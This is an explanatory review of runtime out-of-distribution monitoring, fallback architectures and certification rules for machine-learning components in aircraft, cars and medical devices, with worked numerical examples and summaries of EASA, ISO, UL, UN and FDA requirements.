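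*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) classifies monitors by what they check. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks the stated operating conditions, such as altitude. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the input with the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs that the monitored network will get the input wrong.

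### What a detector computes

The simplest OOD detectors use the network's own confidence. A classifier gives each class k a raw score z_k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

One type of detector raises an alarm if the classifier's highest probability is low. Because the probabilities add up to one, they reflect only how the classes compare with each other. If a cat-or-dog classifier gives "cat" a raw score of 10 and "dog" a score of 7, the probability of "cat" is 95%. Scores of 3 and 0 give the same 95%, although two weak scores may mean that the picture resembles neither animal. Energy detectors therefore use ln Σ e^(z_j), where z_j is the raw score for class j. This is about 10 in the first case and 3 in the second.

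Neither method helps if an unfamiliar picture gets a strong score. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane because its training never required it to learn what aeroplanes look like. A familiar but ambiguous picture can also get a low confidence score and be wrongly flagged as unfamiliar.

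Other detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. The features are the numbers in a late layer of the network, just before it chooses a class. Many detectors use the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for features that vary together:

D = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f is the new input's list of features, μ is the average list for a class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how closely they move together. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An input with the values 2 and 2 is at a distance of 2.1, while one with 2 and −2 is at 8.9, because the training data rarely combine a high value of one feature with a low value of the other. Nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance to the closest training examples rather than to a class average.

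Distance detectors can use only the features the network has learned. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The AUC here is the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a higher alarm score than a familiar one. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. With larger networks, the researchers raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average by keeping only the most useful combinations of features. But choosing those combinations required unfamiliar pictures, and a choice that suited one kind made the detector worse on others.

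A third approach models the inputs without using the classifier. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and a large rebuilding error suggests an unfamiliar image. According to Hodge and colleagues, this method is less accurate near the boundary of the training distribution. Other generative models calculate a probability density for each image, and a low density can be used to flag an image as unfamiliar. This can fail, because models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, consistently give higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

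One explanation is that when an input has many dimensions, the region of highest density can contain almost none of the probability. If 3,072 numbers each independently follow a standard bell curve, the density is highest where all of them are zero, but nearly every sample lies about √3,072, or 55, units from that point. A detector that looks for low density would accept an input at the centre, although the distribution almost never produces one there. Some researchers reject this explanation and blame errors in the models. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use densities. It runs a generative model backwards to turn an image into noise, then tests whether the noise looks like independent draws from a bell curve.

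An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task, and the alarm is triggered when they disagree. This catches inputs for which the training data didn't settle the answer, but misses those on which every network makes the same mistake. For example, five networks that all learned to associate snow with bears would all classify a dog in the snow as a bear. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles inadequate for most safety-critical monitoring during operation, but useful for checking a model beforehand and in systems with low integrity levels.

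Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison in which no method was best on every dataset and network. The simplest method, which uses the highest softmax probability, did better overall than the newer ones.

### Setting the threshold

Developers can set a detector's threshold without any unfamiliar inputs. As in conformal prediction, they hold some familiar inputs out of training and set the threshold so that 5% of those inputs' scores exceed it. The detector will then raise false alarms on about 5% of new familiar inputs. Bomatter and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for their method. It holds even if their generative model is poor, although the detector will then miss more unfamiliar inputs.

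The share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector will catch depends on which inputs arrive, so developers estimate it with stand-ins, usually pictures from another dataset. These estimates can be very misleading. Bomatter and colleagues describe an earlier detector that distinguished CIFAR-10 pictures from celebrity photographs with an AUC of 0.999. The researchers had enlarged the small CIFAR-10 pictures to match the photographs, which blurred them. When they shrank the photographs instead, the AUC fell to 0.502, so the detector had apparently been responding to the blur.

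Unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones are the hardest to detect. Hodge and colleagues cite an experiment in which CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web, detected unfamiliar pictures of this kind with over 90% accuracy. It needed only the names of the unfamiliar classes, but developers cannot supply names for classes they have not anticipated.

### Why most alarms are false

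Suppose one input in 10,000 is out of distribution, and the detector catches 95% of these with a false alarm rate of 5%. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, which divide as follows:

| Images per hour | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 3.4 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Familiar | 1,799.8 | 34,196.6 | 35,996.4 |

Only 3.4 of about 1,803 alarms are real, or 0.2%. Yet the detector is good by the usual measure, AUC, which is 0.99 if its scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width.

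Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and detections. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to fall to about 2 in 100,000. Assuming the same bell curves, the detector would then catch only 21% of unfamiliar images.

The monitor could instead wait for three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur only four or five times an hour. But successive images are nearly identical, so one odd but harmless bridge could set off a long run of alarms. The monitor would also ignore anything that appeared in only one image.

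Waiting for more data works better when the unfamiliar condition lasts. In a fog bank, the share of images that trigger an alarm might rise from 5% to 95% and stay there for minutes, and a monitor could detect that change within seconds. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats detection as a search for such a change. Its monitor tracks the errors of a model that predicts where road users will go, which can be measured once the road users have moved.

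A monitor can detect a change in conditions with a standard method called the cumulative sum, which trades off false alarms against speed of detection. After each error e, the monitor adds ln(g(e)/f(e)) to a running total, where f is the density of errors in familiar conditions and g the density in unfamiliar ones. It resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. Suppose errors are normally distributed, averaging 1 m in familiar traffic and 2 m in unfamiliar traffic, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m in both. The amount added is then 4e − 6, so a typical error in familiar traffic subtracts 2 and a typical error in unfamiliar traffic adds 2. With a threshold of 8, the monitor needs about four errors in unfamiliar traffic to raise an alarm. Doubling the threshold should make false alarms thousands of times rarer, but the monitor then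 needs about eight such errors.

### Limits in theory

Better algorithms cannot remove all detection mistakes. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible performance for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, however much data it has.

Suppose a machine recognises apples by weight alone. It was trained on apples of 150 to 250 g and is then also given pears of 200 to 300 g. A fruit of 220 g could be either. Which answer is more likely to be right depends on how common pears are and how much they weigh, and neither can be learned from data about apples.

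Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even without overlap. If no other fruit ever weighed exactly the same as an apple, the machine would still have data on only a limited number of apple weights, and it would need some assumption about the gaps between them. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the theory to the AUC and again concludes that there may be no single algorithm that works in all cases.

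Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, which lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. A developer still can't use this result to decide whether she has collected enough data, because she does not know which case she is in.

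### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors measure something other than whether an input comes from a different distribution. Confidence-based detectors measure uncertainty about which familiar class to choose, and distance-based detectors measure whether the features are unusual. They found that ensembles, larger models and training on sample outliers do not remove this mismatch, although they accept that some detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks.

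Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would miss some errors and raise some needless alarms, because a system can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling would be unfamiliar but irrelevant to the task, so an alarm would stop the robot unnecessarily.

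Suppose 1% of a network's inputs are unfamiliar, and the network gets 10% of those and 1% of the familiar ones wrong. Out of 100,000 inputs, it makes 100 mistakes on unfamiliar inputs and 990 on familiar ones. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which flags every unfamiliar input and no familiar ones, would raise 1,000 alarms, 900 of them about correct answers, and would miss 91% of the mistakes. It would be much more useful for a network that gets most unfamiliar inputs wrong and hardly any familiar ones.

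Developers can instead judge a monitor by how many of the network's mistakes it catches, as Dario and colleagues recommend for out-of-model-scope monitors. Many of these monitors use the same calculations as OOD detectors, so they differ mainly in what developers tune and test them for. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different check for a network that guides an aircraft to a runway. Researchers first identify the internal features that the network's answer depends on. If those features are absent during a landing, the monitor discards the answer, even if the picture looks normal and the network is confident. The check would miss mistakes the network makes when all the expected features are present.

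### Handing control to a simpler function

An alarm prevents harm only if something acts on it. In the Simplex architecture, a design for control systems, a complex controller runs the system until a monitor detects that the system is heading for an unsafe state. A switch then hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. ASTM F3269-21, a standard for aircraft, uses the same arrangement for functions that engineers cannot prove safe in advance. Engineers must verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but they can show much less about the complex one.

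The switch has to act while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. A car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 m before braking, so an obstacle must be at least 50 m away when the response begins. If the monitor waits two seconds for 20 consecutive alarms at ten images a second, that distance grows to 80 m. Safety therefore depends on the slowest response, but Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report a detector's running time and even fewer consider the worst case.

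Control can also flip back and forth when a system stays near the threshold. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a larger margin to switch back than to switch away. According to *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025), F3269-21 leaves such decisions to its users, with only general guidance on thresholds and little on how the arrangement fits into the usual certification process for aircraft.

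*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulates a fallback for a line of automated vehicles that read speed limit signs. A monitor uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the colours in each picture with those in the training data. If a picture differs too much in red, green or blue, the vehicle stops relying on the sign and switches to a simpler form of cruise control. The test for each colour has a false alarm rate of about 1%, so if the three tests were independent, about 3% of ordinary pictures would trigger the fallback.

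### Flight tests in Germany

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested monitors on a six-rotor drone that stood in for an air taxi. The drone used a network to find people in pictures from a downward-facing camera, so that it would not land on anyone. The team used mannequins instead of people.

The ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical and a fenced area of the airfield. The monitor checked these limits using navigation sensors and a terrain map, so it did not depend on the network. On some of the 12 flights, the team deliberately broke the limits, for example by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45 degrees.

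A random sample of 587 of the 6,993 recorded images was labelled, and it contained 684 mannequins. Precision is the share of the network's detections that were correct, and recall is the share of the mannequins that the network found.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Filtering by simple flight conditions therefore removed most of the network's mistakes, but the network still missed 13% of mannequins inside the ODD, where the monitor would raise no alarm. Torens and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could hover for a few seconds and check many images. The network may still miss the same person in all of them, as with the worn No Entry signs.

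On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone kept to the permitted height, speed and camera angle, so a check on those values alone would have accepted the blurred pictures. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of an image's complexity) hardly changed, so a check on those three properties could also have missed the blur. Only the amount of edges in the picture revealed it, with a score of at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on normal flights. The separation is clear, but it was shown for only one fault, and a severe one.

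The team had not connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the tests did not show that it makes landings safer. It displayed warnings to an operator, who could also look at the pictures. In actual use, an alarm is meant to disable the automatic landing and have a pilot take over. An aircraft that wrongly detects a person can hover or land elsewhere, but Torens and colleagues warn that repeated false detections could use up these alternatives.

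### Guards and fallbacks

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want developers to rely on guards instead of trying to prove that AI components are trustworthy. Testing alone cannot support the strictest claims, and engineers have traditionally filled the gap by understanding how a component works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore surround AI components with several layers of simpler systems that check their behaviour, ending with guards built and verified by conventional methods.

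Such a guard checks whether an action is acceptable, whatever the input looked like, so it can catch mistakes on familiar inputs that an OOD detector would miss. It can also make the reliability target easier to demonstrate. If an AI component makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and its guard misses one such mistake in 1,000, the system fails once in a million hours. Testers could support the guard's miss rate with about 3,000 staged mistakes, if these represent the mistakes that will occur in use.

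This last condition is hard to meet when the guard must perceive its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car usually needs machine learning to perceive other vehicles. If the guard and the car's main system both use cameras, fog may blind both at once, and the guard will then miss far more than one mistake in 1,000. They suggest using different kinds of component, several layers of defence and narrower operating domains, but they present assuring perception as a research problem.

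Lohn, who measured how gradually networks lose accuracy on degraded pictures, objected that detecting unfamiliar inputs helps only where a safe fallback exists. In the base-rate example, suppose the network would be wrong on half of the unfamiliar images the detector catches, and right on all the familiar ones that set off an alarm. The system would then use its fallback about 1,800 times an hour to prevent 1.7 mistakes. This is worthwhile only if using the fallback does less than about a thousandth of the harm of a mistake.

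An air taxi that delays its landing for a minute might meet this condition, since the mistake could kill someone. A car that brakes hard on a motorway probably would not, because any of its 1,800 stops could cause a crash. Lohn's objection also applies to guards, since rejecting an action is useful only if there is a better one to take. A train can usually stop when its controller fails, so Bloomfield and Rushby's approach suits it well. Detecting that the landing network is unreliable does little to help an aircraft in cloud that has no other way to find the runway. Its designers have to give it a second means of landing, make the network reliable in cloud, or keep the aircraft out of cloud.

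## What aviation, automotive and medical rules require

An aircraft designer who bars a learned landing system from use in clouds must still convince a regulator that the system is safe everywhere else. Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices must settle the same four questions about a learned component: how the developer defines its operating domain, what evidence the developer needs inside that domain, what must happen at the domain's edge, and what someone checks after release.

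Aviation, automotive and medical rules differ in how binding they are. Companies must obey laws and regulations but can choose whether to follow a standard, although a customer may require it in a contract and a court may treat it as good practice. Drafts are not binding, but aircraft manufacturers often design to them before they are final because an aircraft takes many years to develop.

### Tracing requirements to code

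Approval of aircraft software depends largely on tracing requirements to code and code back to requirements. For example, a requirement might be that a warning must sound if the landing gear is up below 500 feet. A programmer writes a line that compares the height with 500 and checks the gear, and a reviewer can trace the requirement to that line and back. Testers derive tests from the requirements and record which lines of code the tests run. If no test runs a line, a test or a requirement is missing, or someone has added a function that was not requested.

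This method does not work for a neural network. The program that runs a network is a short loop of multiplications and additions. A test with a single picture can execute almost every line of it without showing how the network will handle the next picture. The network's behavior depends on its weights, and even the small collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu have about 13,000 parameters each. Engineers cannot identify the weight that implements a requirement or show that a weight serves no purpose.

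The joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee that is writing an industry standard for learned components describes the same gap in its presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It contrasts software that people design for other people to read with a machine-produced low-level design that nobody can trace to functional needs. The requirements for learned components are also less complete. Engineers can require a camera system to find the runway, but they cannot break this down into rules about pixels, so the training images have to supply the missing detail. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) likewise attributes the shortcomings of DO-178 and similar standards to the move from requirements to data.

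### Learning assurance in EASA's Concept Paper

In 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which proposes a process called learning assurance to fill this gap. It applies to models that learn from a fixed dataset and do not change after approval. The paper is guidance rather than law, but EASA can cite it in the documents that set conditions for a particular certification project.

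Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and the matching tests up the right. EASA draws its process for machine learning as a W. Developers first specify the data, train the model and verify it. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because the conversion may change its behaviour.

#### The domain and the data

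The applicant (the company seeking approval) derives an operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component from the operating conditions of the whole system. For a camera that guides landings, the system's conditions might include rain and the time of day. The component's domain would add image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Experts must review whether the list of parameters is complete and whether the parameters' ranges and dependencies are correct.

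The applicant then writes requirements for the data, much as it would for software. These requirements cover where each item came from, how people labelled it, how accurate it is, and whether the datasets are complete and representative. The developers divide the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between models, and a test set. For safety-related uses, the test set may not share any data point with the other two. EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data where real data are hard to collect, such as at the limits of the flight envelope.

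If the model does badly on the test set and the developers then try to improve it, the test set may no longer be independent, and they may need to collect a new one. A new test set guards against the overuse that researchers suspected with ImageNet, but a company that fails its final test several times may have to pay for several rounds of flights.

To check whether the data are complete, EASA suggests, among other methods, dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into boxes and counting the data in each. It accepts that most assessments will need considerable expert judgement. The applicant must ultimately have evaluated the model's performance over all pairs of ODD parameters. Testing only pairs keeps the work manageable, but it is weaker than NIST's advice for ordinary software, which is to test combinations of four to six parameters.

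#### Generalisation bounds

EASA asks applicants for a number that limits how much worse the model could do in operation than in development. The generalisation gap, G, is the difference between the two error rates. The applicant chooses a tolerance ε and a small probability δ, and shows that G stays below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. One classical bound in the Concept Paper is

G < √[(v · ln(2N/v) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

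where N is the number of training examples and v is the VC dimension, the measure of a model's complexity that also appears in the bound for a new setting. For a network with a VC dimension of one million, the applicant would need about 124 billion training examples to keep the gap below one percentage point with 95% confidence. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

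Its interim answer is to derive the bound from a large test set, so that the bound does not depend on the model's complexity. With a standard inequality, about 15,000 independent test pictures are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. Collecting that many pictures is realistic, but one point is a wide margin compared with the target for level C aircraft functions, one failure in 100,000 flight hours. The applicant therefore also has to show how the rest of the system compensates for the network's mistakes.

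Both bounds assume that the pictures in operation come from the same distribution as those in the datasets, so EASA treats complete and representative datasets as a precondition for a bound. The number the applicant reports is only as reliable as the judgement that the test flights resemble future flights.

#### Stability and robustness

Three further objectives concern small or adverse changes. Developers have to analyse how much the trained model depends on chance details of training, such as the random starting weights or a few replaced data points. D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that this dependence matters most for inputs unlike the training data. Developers must also show that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt the trained model's behaviour anywhere in its operational design domain (ODD).

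The robustness objective requires tests at the limits of the domain, such as snow or fog for a camera, and outside it. It also requires adversarial cases, which testers design to make the component misbehave even though no requirement describes them. EASA considers formal methods promising for checking robustness but notes that they can so far check only small regions around individual inputs.

Under the Concept Paper, applicants propose and justify the acceptable performance levels for each use, including how well the model must perform in fog. That flexibility suits a regulator with little experience of the technology, but it also lets two applicants meet the same objective with evidence of very different strength.

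#### The edge of the domain and the years in service

The system must be able to monitor whether its inputs are within the operational design domain (ODD), whether its outputs are within the expected limits and what confidence level it assigns to them. EASA wants the input monitor to check the range of each parameter and its distribution. The distribution check matters if, for example, an airline moves an aircraft from Spain to northern Norway. Each snowy approach may be inside the ODD, but if snow was rare in the test data, the error rate measured in testing no longer applies to the aircraft's new routes.

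Issue 02 covers only systems that help a person (Level 1) or act while a person oversees and can override them (Level 2). It therefore assumes that someone can take over when a monitor raises an alarm. Applicants must also describe how people will use the system when it does not perform as expected.

EASA distinguishes three uses of the data that the system records in service. The airline uses them to check that operations remain safe, and the manufacturer uses them to look for unexpected behaviour, including drift in the inputs. After an accident, investigators use them to reconstruct what happened, so an airborne system needs a memory that can survive a crash. EASA does not accept systems that continue to learn in service.

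A company that wants to use an approved model in a new domain must compare that domain with the original one and collect and label data for the differences. It must also repeat the work on generalisation, stability and robustness. EASA gives the example of a function approved for one airport and then proposed for another. This rule addresses the mistake behind Ariane 5 Flight 501, although it would have prevented that failure only if someone had listed the trajectory among the parameters to compare.

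#### The levels that EASA excludes

EASA will at first accept learned components in aircraft only up to level C. It excludes levels A and B because developers do not yet have methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at those levels, and because nobody has much experience of these systems in operation. For models that learn from unlabelled data, it accepts only level D, partly because generalisation bounds are even harder to obtain for them. Designers can normally reduce the burden by giving redundant parts of a system a lower level than the whole, but EASA does not allow this for the parts inside a learned component.

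A network may therefore advise a pilot or search for a runway that the pilot is also looking for, but it must not be the only thing that prevents a crash. EASA says that it will revisit the limit as experience accumulates, but experience at level C will provide little evidence about safety at level A if the statistics in earlier sections are right. A fleet that flies 10 million hours without a failure supports a claim of at most about one failure in 3 million hours, while level A requires at most one in a billion.

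### The state of the aviation proposals

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It starts with the areas of aviation that the Act covers, and EASA hopes to extend the framework to other areas later.

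The specifications are general. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation and says a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each field of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA describes the second notice as the link between the general framework and existing aviation rules. Without that link, an aircraft maker cannot tell from the first notice which evidence it must submit for a particular system. EASA's conference paper lists the first notice, but not a second, among the agency's recent publications.

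EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper guidance on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems based on explicit logic. It also covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with a person watching remotely or with nobody involved, so the pilot can no longer serve as the fallback.

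The aviation industry's standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324 and SAE International as ARP6983, is late. The two organizations started work in 2019, and the first ballot on a full draft closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 they aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The worked examples and supporting information are due in mid-2027.

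The August 2025 draft covered only models that learn offline from labelled data, and it excluded information security and human factors. Like EASA, the committee stopped at level C for aircraft. For air traffic systems it went further, to software assurance level 2, which EASA excludes for now. EASA could therefore refuse a product that follows the finished standard.

The draft also treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, while accepting that a correct model will make some errors. On this view, safety depends on setting the right error thresholds at system level. This can work if the thresholds apply to the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. If they apply to an average over the test set, a model could be "correct" and still fail on most approaches to one snowy airport.

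American manufacturers face a further complication because the FAA's and EASA's approaches are currently different, though complementary, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025). Their paper, *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, proposes either harmonising the two approaches or finding a practical way for both to coexist.

### How ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios

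The main functional safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. But a driver-assistance system can also cause a crash when every part is working as designed. For example, if a car's radar cannot measure height well, the car may brake hard for a steel bridge over the road.

ISO 21448, a voluntary 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers hazards from gaps in the specification, performance limits, such as a radar's, and misuse the maker could have foreseen. Engineers look for triggering conditions, the features of a scene that turn a limitation into dangerous behaviour. They then sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.

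| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm by test that the system handles them | Change the system or restrict its use, then test again |
| Unknown | No action until someone finds them | Search for them, and estimate how much risk remains |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers who know about the bridge could add a camera to confirm what the radar detects, or switch the function off on roads where they cannot solve the problem. If later tests show that the car passes under bridges safely, the scenario moves to the known, non-hazardous group.

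Unknown hazards are more difficult because nobody can write a test for them. Engineers look for them by driving long distances on varied roads, randomly varying simulated scenes and studying accidents. When they find one, they add it to the known hazards and can work on it. The company also sets a target in advance, such as dangerous braking no more than once per million kilometres. To support that claim at 95% confidence, it would need about 3 million kilometres without such an event, on roads representative of customers' driving.

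A company may still not know how close it is to finishing. A statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing gives a rough estimate. Suppose test drivers record 400 surprising events. If 20 of them are the only ones of their type, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new type is about 20/400, or 5%, and fixing every recorded type would remove most of the problem. If 380 of them are the only ones of their type, the chance is about 95%, and fixing every recorded type would hardly reduce the rate of surprises, even though the company would have fixed more types of hazard than in the first case.

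The manufacturer sets the car's operating domain through the design and its stated limits. At the edge of that domain, the car must warn the driver, reduce what it does or stop. After the car goes on sale, ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to watch for hazards it missed and respond to them. Changes on the roads, such as a new kind of electric scooter, can move scenarios back into the hazardous groups even if the car hasn't changed.

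### Learned components and safety cases

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which gives car developers much of the guidance on collecting training data that ISO 21448 leaves out. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and following it is voluntary.

Developers begin with a safety requirement for the vehicle and work out what the learned component must achieve. They define the inputs it must handle and write requirements for the datasets. Then they check the data, analyse how gaps or wrong labels could lead to danger, and test the trained model. They must also plan for operation, including how they will detect changes in the inputs. The results go into an assurance argument that connects the requirements to the evidence.

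This resembles EASA's learning assurance, but car makers do not face the same exclusion of the most critical functions. ISO/PAS 8800 is meant to work with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It sets no universal minimum accuracy for pedestrian detectors, so a company has to defend its own threshold.

UL 4600 is an American standard, first issued in 2020, for products such as driverless cars that operate without human supervision. It centres on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The standard lists many topics the argument must address, so that companies don't omit any by accident. For machine learning, these include the coverage of the training data and the model's behaviour on unusual inputs. The company must also argue that the vehicle will recognise when it is leaving its ODD and respond safely. Independent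 assessors review the case.

UL 4600 calls for indicators that show after release whether the claims in the safety case still hold. Suppose a company claims that its cars fail to detect a pedestrian in time no more than once in 10 million encounters. It could count how often its cars brake late for a pedestrian they should have detected earlier. If late braking becomes five times as common in a new city, that is evidence against the claim, even if no one has been hurt. The count misses pedestrians the cars never detect, because the cars don't brake for them at all.

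UL 4600, like ISO/PAS 8800, sets no minimum level of safety performance. A company can satisfy either document with a well-organised argument that rests on a doubtful assumption about the roads, so the assessor has to catch such assumptions.

### UN rules on automated driving

UN vehicle regulations are binding law in the countries that apply them, including EU members, the UK and Japan. An authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it there. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, was the first to cover cars that drive themselves while the driver attends to something else. It covers a single function, keeping the car in its lane, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It originally limited speed to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h and automatic lane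 changes.

Because the domain is so narrow, the regulation can specify some of the required behaviour with a formula. Under the original text, the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead if the time to collision, when the other vehicle enters the lane, is more than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. The first part is the time allowance for braking at 6 m/s² and the second is the time to respond. If the car is doing 60 km/h and the other vehicle 24 km/h, v is 10 m/s and the limit is about 1.2 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 12 m. The duty applies only if the other vehicle keeps its speed and has visibly moved sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. Testers can check such a rule on a track without knowing anything about the software.

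At the edge of its domain, the car prompts the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the prompt, to bring itself to a stop. For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, it must prompt the driver early enough that it can stop before it gets there. The manufacturer must monitor safety-relevant incidents in service and report critical ones to the authority.

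No formula could cover every situation on a city street, and the UN's next regulation relies on a broader kind of evidence. In January 2026, its working party on automated vehicles approved a draft for automated driving systems in general, and the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations plans to vote on it in June. New UN regulations take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one could not bind manufacturers before about the start of 2027.

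Under the draft, the manufacturer must present a safety case and pass an audit of how it manages safety. The authority checks the claims with tests on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer reports on the system's performance after release. The draft makes the safety case a condition of approval, whereas under UL 4600 it is voluntary. A few days of road tests cannot confirm a claim about rare crashes, so the authority will depend heavily on the manufacturer's argument before release and its reports afterwards.

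### Medical devices and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for an intended use, which includes the patients it is for and the people who will operate it. The intended use works much like an ODD. An early example is IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The FDA authorised it in 2018, citing a study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care clinics, the kind of place where doctors would use it. The program correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. The FDA warned against screening people with certain existing eye problems, and the program worked with pictures from one model of camera.

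Medical machine-learning devices rely mostly on labels and people to prevent their use outside the intended domain. A nurse, for example, has to know which patients should not be screened. A program can reject a blurred picture, but the FDA has no general rule requiring a device to detect patients unlike those in its training or test data. Hospitals also do not have to repeat the manufacturer's study on their own patients before buying an authorised device, although the results for Epic's sepsis model suggest that they should.

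Manufacturers of medical devices that use machine learning want to retrain them, for example to support a second camera. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA, which can take months. Section 515C, which Congress added to the main US law on medical devices in December 2022, lets the FDA authorise changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer may then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

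The FDA's guidance on these plans, which it made final in December 2024, recommends three parts:

1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for making it, with the data, the retraining method, the tests, the pass marks and the way in which users will receive the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose the plan for a second camera requires the program to detect more than 85% of diseased eyes, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. If it finds 450 of 500 diseased eyes in pictures from the new camera, its rate is 90% and the interval starts at about 87%, so the manufacturer can release the update. If it finds 90 of 100, the rate is the same, but the interval starts at about 84% and the update fails. The manufacturer set this requirement before it had the results, so it cannot relax it afterwards.

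The law is binding, while the guidance describes what the FDA expects and allows other approaches. The guidance is also more permissive than EASA's in letting a plan include changes that the software makes automatically. The protection is strongest for changes that the manufacturer can foresee. A plan for adding a second camera does not help if the population changes in a way that nobody described, and the manufacturer may need a new submission to respond outside its plan.

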